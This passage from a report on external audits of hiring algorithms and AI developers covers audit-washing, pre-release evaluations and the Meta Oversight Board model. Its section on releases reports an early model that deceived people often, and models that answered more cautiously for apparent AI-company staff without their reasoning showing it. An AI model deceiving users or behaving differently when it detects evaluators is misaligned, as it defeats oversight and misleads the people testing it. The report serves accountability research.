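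Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to have all belonged to one group, so the researchers also did the calculation assuming that they were distributed like the known applicants. The share then fell to 28%. A reported ratio above 0.8 was therefore often weaker evidence that a tool met the four-fifths rule than it appeared, though neither figure measures how many tools broke the rule.

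Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows invented test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to produce impact ratios close to 1, so any tool would probably do well in an audit of this kind.

Employers may share an audit based on real records from several companies, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. Four companies that used HireVue's software appeared to have published some identical results. The source of the data matters because the same software can affect applicants differently if one employer selects the top 10% of scores and another selects the top half.

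One auditor marked tools as "passed" even though it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. Researchers found no published audit in which that firm had marked a tool as failing. Another report, based entirely on test data, showed every result in green.

*Audit-washing* is the use of an audit to appear accountable without being so. Raji and colleagues describe a similar danger in environmental and social ratings, where vague standards can turn a certificate into "cheap talk". A bad audit can be worse than none, because a buyer who sees a green label may decide not to run a test that would have found the problem.

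Auditors can reduce the danger by stating clearly what they tested, which thresholds they used and what data they lacked. Diakopoulos adds that good methods make it harder for a company to dismiss an unwelcome result. Publishing the number of unknown applicants next to each impact ratio would take almost no effort.

### Outside findings and AI releases

With the most advanced models, evaluators often report problems privately and the developer fixes them before release. This can prevent harm, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the evaluator made a difference. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived people so often. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. The company had also found related faults through its own testing, so it might have made the changes without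 Apollo's advice.

The same year, American government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is clearer evidence that outsiders changed a product, but the fix was quick and served the company's interests. A recommendation to delay a profitable model for six months would be a much harder test of outsiders' influence.

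In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI developers slow down and that evaluators embedded in the companies confirm they had done so. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that these evaluators would mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. The law professor Lilian Edwards warns that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may lose their independence.

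A model may respond differently depending on who is using it, as well as when it detects signs of a test. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effect was small on average, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer showed that they had identified the user.

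### What Meta's Oversight Board can teach

A company can promise in advance to listen to outsiders. Meta has agreed to follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts and to respond publicly to its broader recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). But Meta can respond by refusing a recommendation, so this number does not show how often the board changed Meta's policies.

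Three members of the Oversight Board have recommended its approach to AI companies. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) draws on Nossel's experience on the board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) argues that companies should learn from it before a disaster. As described in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), that argument includes independent overseers who represent the public and standards that come from outside the company. All three members have an interest in presenting the board as a success.

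Many outside reviews of AI developers now check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so external standards would be a real change. Publishing the reasons for decisions would also help. An essay in Just Security points out that OpenAI's safety committee does not make its decisions public, and that the committee did not stop the company from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution.

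The board's binding power may be harder to copy. It can order Meta to restore one post, which costs the company almost nothing. An AI board could rule on similarly narrow questions, such as whether a chatbot's reply to a teenager broke the company's published rules. But holding back a new model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies would let outsiders order that unless a law required it.

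### Missed harms and unfounded alarms

Investigators can miss a harmful system or wrongly report one that works well. How much evidence someone should demand before acting depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Suppose a campaign group warns that a city's fraud score discriminates, and the city has to decide whether to suspend it during an investigation. If the group is right and the city carries on, wrongful checks and delayed benefits will cost families €900,000. If the group is wrong and the city suspends the score, €100,000 of fraud will go undetected. Suspending the score has the lower expected cost if the probability that the group is right is above

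100,000 / (100,000 + 900,000) = 0.1,

or 10%. The city should then act on a warning that is probably false. If the costs were the other way round, it should wait until it was at least 90% sure.

The sums are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. It is also easy to claim a harm so large that the formula would justify stopping almost any system on the slightest suspicion. People who use this reasoning should therefore have to defend their estimates of both the size of the harm and its probability.

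Families usually bear the consequences of a missed harm, while the city bears those of an unfounded alarm, so officials have a reason to demand more proof than the families would. Investigators may give too little thought to the damage a false accusation can do. A small supplier, for example, could lose its customers over a faulty calculation.

Suspending a useful system can also hurt the people it serves. If a hospital stopped using a risk score, some patients might lose extra care they needed. Until someone had checked the score, the hospital could instead keep using it and have doctors review patients just below the cut-off. A request for records or a second test can be justified by weaker evidence than a permanent ban.

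New York City's law on AI hiring tools seems to have discouraged some employers from using them, without settling whether the tools were harmful. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. *Null Compliance* reports that one company said it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This may have spared applicants there a biased score, or it may have replaced a fair score with a biased recruiter's judgment. No law requires employers to publish bias audits of their human recruiters, so nobody can compare the recruiters with the tools.
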